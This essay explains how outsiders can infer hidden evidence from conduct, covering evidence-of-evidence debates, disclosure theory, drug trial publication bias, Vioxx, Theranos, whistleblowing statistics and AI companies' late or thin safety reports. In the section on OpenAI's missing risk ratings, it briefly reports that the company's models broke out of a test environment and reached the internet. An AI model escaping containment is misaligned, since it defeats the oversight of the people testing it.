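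Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that novices can't apply these criteria as Goldman hopes, because doing so requires expertise they lack. A well-prepared industry spokesman can beat a real expert in debate. Agreement among experts is no easier for novices to judge, because scientists have good reasons to depend on one another, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Climate contrarians exploit this by dismissing the consensus as groupthink. In Levy's view, the criteria mostly help people who already trust some sources extend that trust to new ones.

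This is a strong objection to relying on debates and head counts. It is weaker against track records, at least where the result is as easy to see as an eclipse, and against costly acts such as withdrawing a best-selling drug, which an outsider can recognize without knowing any chemistry.

### Is evidence of evidence evidence?

Anyone who infers difficulty from behavior assumes that a sign that insiders have evidence is itself evidence. The philosopher Richard Feldman defended this idea in a 2007 paper on religious disagreement, with the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence." Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, quote his example of two detectives. One has evidence against a suspect called Lefty and the other has evidence against Righty. When each learns that the other has an equally good case, both should suspend judgment, even though neither has seen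 the other's file.

*Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (Fitelson, 2011) gives a counterexample much like the heart and the red jack in the previous section. Someone draws a card from a full deck, and John knows which card it is. An onlooker learns only that it is black. This doubles the chance that John knows the card is the ace of spades, and his knowing that would be conclusive evidence that it is an ace. But a black card is no more likely to be an ace than a red one.

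The same thing can happen with conduct. Suppose people know that a carmaker is about to recall a model, and then learn that the recall is for a software update. This makes it more likely that the engineers have found a dangerous fault in the software, and less likely that they have found one in the axles, which an update could not fix. The overall chance that the car is dangerous may not have changed, but an outsider who considers only the software will think the evidence of danger has grown.

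In *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, Tal and Comesaña explain what went wrong. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John has one particular piece of evidence for an ace, but no more likely that he has conclusive evidence for an ace of some kind. They argue that the slogan should be about whether evidence exists, whoever has it. They add the condition that the sign must not defeat the evidence it points to, because a message such as "there is evidence for this, but it is false" is evidence of evidence and still counts against the claim.

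Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, gives a different condition. Evidence of evidence is evidence if the sign doesn't make the conclusion less likely, whether an outsider assumes that the insiders have strong evidence or assumes that they don't. In his example, the head of a department has announced a meeting for 4:30 tomorrow, but a trusted colleague is confident that it is at 3:30 today. The colleague may know that the time has changed, or that the announcement had a typo. Either way, his confidence is a reason to think the meeting is today. The earlier example of the engineer who resigns over an unfunded repair doesn't meet Roche's condition, because the resignation makes a hard problem less likely even assuming that the test results were bad.

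Feldman revised his principle to say that anyone who has evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim also has some evidence for the claim. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, show that this is true but trivial, because any fact E entails "E or the claim is true", which always gives the claim some support. Eder and Brössel criticize Tal and Comesaña's own principle and would treat evidence of evidence as evidence about what another person knows and how they reason. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, argues that two earlier objections to that principle fail and offers one of his own.

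An outsider doesn't need a principle that holds in every case, because the likelihood ratio can be estimated for the behavior at hand.

### The charge of fallacy

People who cite a company's conduct are often accused of arguing ad hominem, which means rejecting a claim because of who makes it, or of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by where it came from. The charge is correct when the argument is available and an outsider can check it. If a company publishes a complete proof that its design is safe, its profits from the design are no reason to reject the proof. An executive who warns that a technology is dangerous while selling it may be a hypocrite, and the sales may be evidence of what he really believes, but they don't refute his reasons.

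The charge of fallacy fails when a claim depends on someone's word. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. If he then stopped believing the descriptions, it would be absurd to call that a fallacy, because he had accepted them only on the assumption that the speaker could see. A company's statement that its unpublished tests went well also depends on the speaker's word. Many real cases are mixed. When a paper reasons from data that only the company holds, readers should judge the reasoning on its merits and treat the data as testimony.

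If a spokesman would call a product safe whatever the tests found, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and listeners should keep the estimate they had before he spoke. It would be a fallacy to conclude that the product is dangerous because he has a motive to deny it. That conclusion would require him to be more likely to call the product safe when it is dangerous than when it is safe, and a motive alone doesn't show that.

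### The order of work

An outsider should assess the technical arguments first and use conduct only to help with what they leave uncertain. The outsider can read the arguments, or find someone who can, and write down an estimate before looking at conduct such as resignations. The next step is to list the open questions, such as whether an unpublished test went well or whether a key step in a proof is sound. For each question, the outsider can look for conduct that depends on the answer, and estimate *p* and *q* for insiders who have also seen everything already published. Conduct that bears on none of these questions can be left out.

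If the hidden evidence later becomes public, it should replace the conduct in the calculation. Suppose an engineer's resignation has raised an estimate from 20 percent to 37 percent, and the company then publishes the results the engineer had seen, which turn out to be good. An outsider who applies the likelihood ratio for those results to the 37 percent estimate will get 13 percent. The right answer is 6 percent, which comes from applying the ratio to the original 20 percent, because the resignation mattered only as a clue to those results.

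## How to read what is published and what is withheld

A company that has tested its product and likes the results will usually publish them. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders may suspect that its results were bad. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, this suspicion alone would push almost every company into publishing. Those conditions often fail, so silence can be anything from strong evidence of bad results to almost no evidence, depending on the company.

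### Why silence should give bad results away

Suppose five companies have each tested a product, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers know that every company has a score, but not which score is whose. A company can withhold its score but cannot lie about it, and publishing costs nothing. Buyers pay more for products they think are better.

Suppose five companies have products that score 1 to 5, one at each score. If no company publishes its score, buyers expect every product to be average, which is 3. The company with the 5 would do better by publishing, so it does. The average among the four silent companies is now 2.5, so the company with the 4 publishes too. The average falls to 2, so the company with the 3 publishes, and then to 1.5, so the company with the 2 publishes. Only the company with the 1 stays silent, and buyers can work out its score anyway.

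Economists call this unraveling. Grossman derived it for sellers in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom derived it for a salesman who knows more than his customer in *Good News and Bad News*. Both assumed that the seller wants the product to look good. But some organizations would rather hide a success. For example, Flyorov noticed the absence of papers on fission, and codebreakers withhold cryptographic findings. An outsider therefore needs to know what an organization wants people to believe before drawing conclusions from its silence.

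### Why companies with good results sometimes keep quiet

Publishing a result can cost a company money, because it may help a competitor copy the product or give a lawyer material for a lawsuit. Robert Verrecchia added this cost to the theory in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. Let *t* be the score at which publishing and silence are worth the same to a company. Publishing is worth *t* − 10, and silence is worth *t*/2, the average score of all the companies below *t*. The two are equal when *t* is 20, so every company below 20 keeps quiet. If publishing costs 30 points, *t* rises to 60, and many of the silent companies have respectable scores.

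Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether there is anything to publish. Ronald Dye worked out what follows in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that 75 of 100 companies have run the test, that the other 25 haven't, and that a company has no way to prove it hasn't. A company with a bad score can now hide among the untested ones. If *p* is the share of companies that have run the test, those with scores below this threshold stay silent:

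*t* = 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

With *p* at 0.75, the threshold is 33. Half of the 50 silent companies are then untested, so they have no results to withhold. Their products would score 50 on average, and those of the 25 silent companies that did test average about 17. The average for the whole silent group is 33, so a company with a score of 33 gains nothing by publishing.

If 96 of the 100 companies have run the test, the threshold falls to 17. Of the silent companies, four have not run the test and 16 are hiding a bad score.

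A company always stays silent about a product that would score below the threshold, but it stays silent about a better one only if it hasn't run the test. If three-quarters of companies have run the test, silence is therefore four times as likely for a product below the threshold as for a better one (1 divided by 0.25). This likelihood ratio rises to 25 if 96 percent have run it. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that an outsider should start by finding out whether the company is certain to have results. Silence can be several times stronger as evidence when a law requires the test or a former employee remembers running it.

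### Whether people are suspicious enough

Jin, Luca and Martin tested unraveling in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. The sender could not misreport the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Showing the number was free and every receiver knew that the sender had one, so by Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning receivers should have taken silence to mean a very low number.

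Senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld numbers, at least when they played without repeated feedback. The senders also said what they expected receivers to do, and on average they were right. Those who withheld a number therefore understood the game and correctly expected receivers to give them too much credit.

Few outsiders get the feedback that would correct this, since a company's unpublished results may never be published. A short VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure research recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. But the experiment removed every innocent reason for silence. Fischhoff and Shaklee's experiments suggest that people tend to neglect other possible causes of a behavior, so where innocent reasons exist, people may well make the opposite mistake and read too much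 into silence.

### Antidepressant trials and a measured ratio

Drug trials are one of the few settings where researchers can measure how much more likely unfavorable results are to go unpublished than favorable ones. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register every trial it intends to use in its application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and must later submit the results. Researchers who obtain the FDA's files can see which trials never reached a journal and how they came out.

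Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) did this for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

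| What happened to the trial | Older drugs, positive | Older drugs, not positive | Newer drugs, positive | Newer drugs, not positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not published | 1 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 | 15 | 2 |
| Published as not positive | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 38 | 36 | 15 | 15 |

Among the older drugs, 61 percent of the trials that were not positive went unpublished (22 of 36), against 2.6 percent of the positive ones (1 of 38). The ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is about 23. A trial picked at random from the 74 had a 49 percent chance of not being positive. Knowing that it was unpublished raises that chance to 96 percent.

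The ratio of 23 is imprecise because it depends on a single unpublished positive trial. A second such trial would have cut it to about 12. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 160, and even the low end is above the ratio of 2.33 in the earlier example of insiders acting on bad news.

Of the 48 trials that journals presented as positive, 11 were not positive according to the FDA. Those 11 articles highlighted a different result from the one the researchers had originally said they would measure, and nine of them left the original result out. A trial presented as positive therefore had a 77 percent chance of really being positive. The companies may not be solely to blame for the unpublished trials, since Turner and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had failed to submit papers or editors had rejected them.

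If a trial goes unpublished, that is much stronger evidence that the trial failed than that the drug doesn't work. The FDA approved all 12 drugs, including those with several failed trials. Turner and colleagues calculated an average benefit over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations from the published articles alone and 0.31 from all the trials. Leaving out the unpublished trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were, but it did not hide a group of ineffective drugs.

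### What changed when the rules changed

Publication rules became stricter between the older and newer drugs. In 2004 a group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 US law then required companies to register many trials publicly and provided for a public database of basic results.

For the newer drugs the ratio is 40 percent divided by zero, which is undefined. A common correction for small samples adds half a trial to each count of published and unpublished trials. This gives a ratio of about 13 for the newer drugs and 16 for the older ones, a difference far too small to be meaningful with so few trials. So there is no good evidence that an unpublished trial became a weaker sign of a bad result. The share of disappointing trials that went unpublished did fall, from 61 percent to 40 percent. Positive articles also became more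 believable, because 15 of the 17 trials published as positive really were positive.

This fits Dye's theory fairly well. Registration lets outsiders know that a trial exists, so there is less to gain from hiding its result. In the list that Turner and colleagues printed in 2022, all 22 trials with a registry number reached a journal in some form. The six unpublished trials had no number, and five of them were trials of one drug, vilazodone. Registration may not explain the whole difference, since trials without a number may be older. They also point out that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved matters without any new rules. Enforcement of the 2007 law had been so lax that more than $5 billion in fines had accrued uncollected.

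### Vioxx

The FDA's files revealed what the unpublished antidepressant trials had found. The history of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, shows how much an outsider could have learned while the question was still open.

Merck designed Vioxx to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers, and tested this in a trial called VIGOR. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older drug. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, but 0.4 percent had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent on naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck argued that naproxen was preventing them.

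Outsiders could see a good deal of what happened next:

- In February 2001 the FDA made its own review of VIGOR public. It counted 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.
- In May 2001 Merck issued a press release about the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". In September the FDA wrote to the company that this claim was "simply incomprehensible".
- In August 2001 Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol published *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated with Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, which used the FDA's figures and called for a trial designed to measure the danger to the heart. Merck completed no such trial before it withdrew the drug.
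- In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label with the VIGOR heart data on it.
- In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx. A trial in people with a history of colon polyps, this time against placebo, had found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those taking the drug.

Other facts came out only through lawsuits and the inquiries around them. In March 2000, after seeing the VIGOR results, Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an email that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there". In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal* published an expression of concern about the VIGOR article. The article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, and the editors had learned that at least two of its authors knew of them months before publication. The authors replied that the three heart attacks came after a cutoff date set in advance. The heart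 attacks had been in the FDA's public review since 2001, but the lawsuits revealed who had known about them and when.

The most important hidden evidence came from two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems, which Psaty and Kronmal (2008) reconstructed from court documents in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment*. An internal Merck analysis of April 2001 counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among a similar number assigned to placebo. In July the company sent the FDA figures that left out deaths that occurred long after patients had stopped treatment. Those figures showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. Naproxen could not explain either difference, because nobody in these trials was given it.

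An outsider in 2001 could have concluded nothing from Merck's silence about the April analysis, because nobody outside the company knew the analysis existed. Merck's reassuring press release was almost no evidence either, since the company would probably have issued something similar whether or not its scientists were worried. The best public evidence was the 20 heart attacks against 4. To explain that gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. With only 24 events the gap was uncertain, but it was a better reason to worry than anything in Merck's conduct. Anyone who read the technical evidence first, as the previous section recommends, would have been alarmed three years before the withdrawal.

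Merck's failure to run a heart trial is harder to read as evidence of what its executives believed. They might have accepted the naproxen explanation and thought a trial would be a waste of money, or they might have doubted it and feared the result. The effect of not running the trial is clear, since the question stayed open while millions of people kept taking the drug.

### Theranos and the other silent start-ups

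Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how reliable medical research is, pointed out in a short article called *Stealth Research* that the company was worth about $9 billion and had published essentially nothing about its technology in the peer-reviewed medical literature. He objected that nobody outside the company could tell whether the tests worked, but he did not accuse it of fraud.

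In October 2015, John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on ordinary machines made by other companies. In 2016 the company voided two years of results from its own device, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

The alarm about Theranos was justified, but its empty publication list was weak evidence of fraud, because most similar companies had a similar record. In *Stealth Research: Lack of Peer-Reviewed Evidence from Healthcare Unicorns*, Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis (2019) looked up the publications of health-care start-ups valued at a billion dollars or more. They found that most had contributed little or nothing of note to the scientific literature. They took this as a reason to worry about the whole group, which is fair.

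Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of start-ups have technology that doesn't work, and that 90 percent of those publish next to nothing, compared with 60 percent of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so learning that a start-up publishes next to nothing raises the chance that its technology doesn't work from 10 percent to about 14 percent. That would be enough to justify asking for data before sending blood to the company, but not enough to justify calling it a fraud.

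Theranos defended its secrecy as a way to protect trade secrets, which is a decent reason not to publish the design of a machine but a poor reason not to publish a comparison of its results with an ordinary laboratory's on blood from the same patients. Such a study would cost little for a company worth billions and would reveal nothing about how the machine works. A start-up with an accurate test has every reason to run one. An outsider who asked only about this comparison would have ruled out most of the innocent explanations for its absence, and could have given that absence a much higher likelihood ratio than the general lack of papers deserved.

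### Late and missing safety reports at AI companies

Companies that build advanced AI models usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, with each major release. It describes the tests they ran, such as tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 and 2026, several reports were late, incomplete or never published.

| Model | Released | Safety report |
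|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | Six pages, about three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About six weeks later |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | None of its own |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | None of its own |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | July 8, 2026 | Six days later |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Published without promised risk ratings |
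| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Published without promised risk ratings |

Fortune (2025) reported critics' claims that Google had broken commitments it made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google called this "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report once the model left its preview stage. Fortune also quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the six pages Google did publish "meager". OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI said it had tested the model internally, but the company at first published nothing to support this.

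The delayed reports give a rough idea of what the delays had concealed. Google's technical report of June 2025 found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the capability levels it treats as critical, although the model had set off an early warning about its cyberattack capabilities. xAI's card for Grok 4, dated August 2025, showed that without its safeguards the model did better than human experts on a test of practical virology. The companies might not have wanted to publicize these findings, but neither had to report that a model had crossed one of the limits the company had set.

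Two cases are too few to calculate a ratio, and AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files that would make it possible. Lateness alone is probably weak evidence of bad results. Google and xAI both published reports late within a few months of each other, and a team that rushed out a model with good results may not have written its report yet either. When Google later released Gemini 3 Pro, it published a separate safety report that explains how the company thinks a model might help someone cause large-scale harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* summarizes that report's finding, which was that this model, too, had reached no critical level. Lateness still has consequences, because for those weeks people use the model while nobody outside the company can check its tests.

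Outsiders can easily overrate a gap in what is published, as two of OpenAI's Pro models show. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) found that the system card for GPT-5.4 covered only the ordinary version, not the more powerful and expensive Pro. They had discovered the problem when they accidentally spent $6,000 testing the previous Pro model instead of the cheaper version. They estimated that this earlier Pro model had been the best available at some risky biology tasks for about two months, with no published safety tests.

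A commenter then pointed out that Pro models are probably the ordinary models with extra software that makes several attempts and picks the best. OpenAI seems to think that testing the ordinary model is enough. The missing cards also went back at least to o3-pro in 2025. Mahajan and the co-author added a prominent correction but still recommended that outsiders test such systems themselves. Their recommendation was reasonable, because OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology, since the ordinary version was near a danger threshold and extra computing could raise its scores. But when a company habitually publishes no card for this kind of product, an outsider learns very little from one more missing card. Before treating a missing report as a warning sign, an outsider should check what the same company did with its last few comparable releases.

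The same check makes other gaps more noticeable. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for minor updates and even for an image generator, so releasing a major new model without one would depart from the company's usual practice.

### What the reports leave out

A report can appear on time and still omit the point that matters. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, is organized around malicious use and loss of control (a model acting against the wishes of the people running it). It also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

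Grok 4.5 came out on July 8, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It had no model card, which Handy AI's *Model Drop* noted the next day. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed on July 14 and opened with a long series of coding benchmarks. xAI revised it on July 20. Grok 4.6 launched on August 12, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). xAI states that the primary purpose of the Grok 4.6 card is to detail the model's capabilities. The safety topics it lists include cyberattacks, biology, mental health and "behaviors". Loss of control and manipulation no longer have their own entries, though "behaviors" may cover part of them.

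A topic that disappears from a series of reports deserves more attention than one that never appeared. The company has shown that it can run the test, which in Dye's terms gives outsiders more reason to think that a result exists. A new team or a new template could also explain the change. Outsiders can partly check for this by seeing whether harmless topics disappeared at the same time.

More than one company is publishing thinner reports. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic's safety documentation had got worse in ways that also appear in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and calls this a pattern across the leading companies. A few choices did seem specific to Anthropic, which had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. As with the health-care start-ups, a shared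 habit is weak evidence about which company has something to hide, though it is a good reason to want better reports from all of them.

### When the law requires a report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks. A duty to report rules out some innocent explanations for silence, much as trial registration did for drugs, but under SB 53 each company still decides what its framework promises.

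The law also makes candor riskier. In a February 2026 safety report, OpenAI rated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, cited this rating to argue that OpenAI had broken the law, because the company's framework seemed to require extra safeguards for such a model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Nobody could have made the accusation if the report had been vaguer. Verrecchia described this kind of harm from disclosure, which gives even a company with little to hide a reason to write less.

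In May OpenAI published a new framework to comply with California's AI safety law. The company promised to rate each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had rated both models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

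Two overlapping sets of rules, and staff who kept using the familiar one, would explain OpenAI's missing ratings at least as well as an attempt to hide an alarming finding about loss of control. The ratings are missing in all four areas, including cyberattacks, where OpenAI openly gave Astra the worst rating its older rules allow. In July the company had also disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet, a very embarrassing fact about loss of control. A company hiding bad results would more likely have withheld those two facts than a number on a new form.

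On this evidence, the missing ratings should change an outsider's estimate of the danger only slightly. They are better evidence about how seriously OpenAI takes the paperwork it wrote for California. If later cards gave ratings for cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation and left only loss of control blank, unfamiliarity with the form would no longer explain the omission, and it would be worth taking seriously.

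## How to read resignations and internal dissent

A company's managers decide what goes into a safety report, but an employee can resign without their approval. A resignation can therefore reveal something the managers would rather hide, though it usually doesn't, because people also leave jobs for better pay, to move to a new city or to get away from a boss. When researchers have counted departures that looked suspicious, they have found that nothing bad followed most of them.

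### What to ask about a departure

An outsider who hears that someone has quit should try to answer these questions:

- What post did the person hold, and what could they see from it? An engineer who ran the tests knows the results, while a sales manager may have heard only rumors.
- What did they give up? Walking away from valuable shares is a costly act, but moving to a better-paid job is not.
- What did they say about the technology, and what did they say about the people running the company?
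- What did a contract or a lawyer forbid them to say?
- How many people leave similar posts in an ordinary year?

The last answer, which news reports seldom include, sets *q*, the chance of seeing the act when insiders have had no bad news. Suppose a safety team has 20 members, each with a 15 percent chance (an invented figure) of leaving in any year for ordinary reasons. If they decide independently, at least one will leave in 96 percent of years, so a headline about one departure is almost no evidence. Eight departures in a year would be stronger evidence, because ordinary turnover would produce that many less than once in a hundred years.

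The job of the person who resigns or dissents matters because few people in a large company see trouble early. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* describes a study in which employees' overall ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations while financial misconduct was under way. The drop came mainly from older employees, those in the company's headquarters state, and those more likely to be managers. Other employees may have learned of the misconduct only when the public did.

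### Who speaks up, and who stays quiet

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, identified who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for small sums. For each case left, they searched roughly 800 news articles to find the person or organization that first brought the alleged fraud to light.

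Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 percent), whose job it is to look. But somebody else exposed the fraud in five cases out of six, although employees at many of these companies must have known something.

Silence from employees is therefore weak evidence that a company is honest. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that a company is committing fraud at 10 percent (an invented figure) and assumes that employees never make false accusations. If no employee comes forward, the outsider should lower that estimate only to 8.4 percent. This is still slightly too low, because all 216 frauds eventually came to light, and employees probably did no better at exposing frauds that stayed hidden.

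Speaking up often damages an employee's career. Of the employees who exposed fraud and were publicly named, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly. In 45 percent of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Financial rewards can make people more willing to take the risk. People who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, and such frauds are most common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41 percent of the fraud cases in healthcare, against 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare workers are unlikely to be three times as good at noticing fraud, so employees in other industries probably knew about many frauds and kept quiet.

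Companies can also pay people to stay and perhaps to keep quiet. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) is a study of stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a fixed price and so gain value as the share price rises. According to Posner (2016), the study covered 784 lawsuits over financial misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011.

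The companies that misreported granted ordinary employees options worth 2.49 percent of their shares while the misreporting went on, compared with 1.62 percent at similar companies. Among them, grants averaged 1.37 percent where an employee blew the whistle and 2.44 percent where nobody did. Fortune (2017) reported that the rate of grants dropped by 32 percent once the misreporting stopped.

An employee with many options loses money if a scandal breaks, so the pattern is consistent with companies buying silence, but there are other possible explanations. Options are more attractive when a company's reported profits are rising fast, and employees who are getting rich may be less inclined to look for problems. Call and colleagues admit they could not observe why anyone stayed silent, and a published discussion of the study calls the evidence "largely circumstantial". Still, an outsider who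 knows that a company's staff hold a lot of its stock should expect fewer of them to speak up after bad news, and should read less into their silence.

Anonymous reviews are much less risky for their writers. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) used comments from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their companies. They trained a program to find words that appeared more often before a company broke the law than at similar companies that did not, then tested the resulting score on cases it had not learned from. The data covered more than 4,000 public companies from 2008 to 2016, according to Wadds' *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*. The warning words included "favoritism", "hostile", "strict" and "bureaucracy", according to Good Jobs First, which supplied the data on violations.

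The score helped predict violations even after Campbell and Shang accounted for a company's size, performance, press coverage, industry and past violations. It worked best over longer periods and at companies with little history of misconduct, where outsiders have the least other evidence. It also rose before employees filed formal whistleblower complaints. None of these words describes a crime or a faulty product, so the reviews are direct evidence only of how managers treat people. Campbell and Shang give no false alarm rate in their summary, and an outsider would need one before acting on a bad score at one company.

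### How often the alarm is false

Studies of directors and auditors allow a rough count of false alarms. Independent directors sit on a company's board but aren't employees of the company, and they can lose their reputations if a scandal breaks while they are there. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed them at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010. At least one independent director left in 36.8 percent of company-years, mostly because of age.

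Fahlenbrach and colleagues therefore separated out the surprise departures. They built a statistical model that predicted departures from factors such as a director's age, other jobs and attendance record, and the company's performance. A departure counted as a surprise if the director's predicted chance of staying another year was above 75 percent. They then looked for bad events in the next 12 months: a restatement of accounts because of irregularities, a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud, a badly received merger or an extreme fall in the share price.

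Expected departures did not predict bad events. After a surprise departure, the chance of a bad event was about 3 percentage points higher than the usual 18.8 percent, so about 78 of every 100 surprise departures were false alarms, even with this broad definition of a bad event. For restatements alone, the chance rose by 0.4 percentage points from 1.57 percent, so about 98 of every 100 surprise departures were false alarms.

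Outside directors leave somewhat more often when their company is committing fraud. Alpha Architect's *Go Before the Whistle Blows* summarizes a study by Gao, Kim, Tsang and Wu that compared companies during a fraud with others of similar size in the same industry. Unexpected turnover among outside directors was 19.49 percent at the companies committing fraud and 12.31 percent at the others. Turnover was higher still when the fraud was more serious.

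A change of auditor is a stronger sign. *Data Points* (2025), by staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors, covers serious restatements from 2005 to 2024. Companies must announce these because investors can no longer rely on the earlier accounts. In the year before their restatement, 29 percent of these companies had changed auditor, compared with an average of 11 percent of all companies. About 3 percent of companies make a serious restatement in a given year, so a change of auditor raises the chance of one to about 8 percent. The figures include every change of auditor, whether the auditor quit or the company dismissed it.

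CFO Brew's *Accounting shortage may contribute to CFO turnover* (2024) reports that 28 percent of listed companies that admitted serious weaknesses in their financial controls changed finance chief within a year, compared with about 22 percent of those that reported none.

| Sign | Kind of trouble | Approximate likelihood ratio | False alarms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise exit of an independent director | Any of four bad events within a year | 1.2 | 78 |
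| Unexpected turnover of outside directors | Fraud already under way | 1.6 | Not known |
| Change of finance chief | Weak financial controls | 1.3 | Not known |
| Change of auditor | Serious restatement within a year | 2.8 | 92 |

The ratios are rough calculations from the published averages. The ratio for finance chiefs may not measure foresight at all, since a board that discovers weak controls may fire the person responsible for them. Even the largest ratio is close to the 2.33 in the invented example of insiders acting on bad news. An outsider can learn only a little from one unexplained exit at a company.

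The stated reasons for a departure are not much help. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite research showing that directors generally don't give their true reasons for leaving. Companies are no more candid about why they dismiss auditors. *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, reports that the reasons companies give don't help predict a restatement.

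The date is more useful. In a study by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens, which the same college describes in *Investors*, dismissing an auditor after the second quarter of the financial year doubled the odds of a restatement over the next two years. A new auditor hired that late has little time to learn the accounts, so a company with no urgent reason to switch would normally wait.

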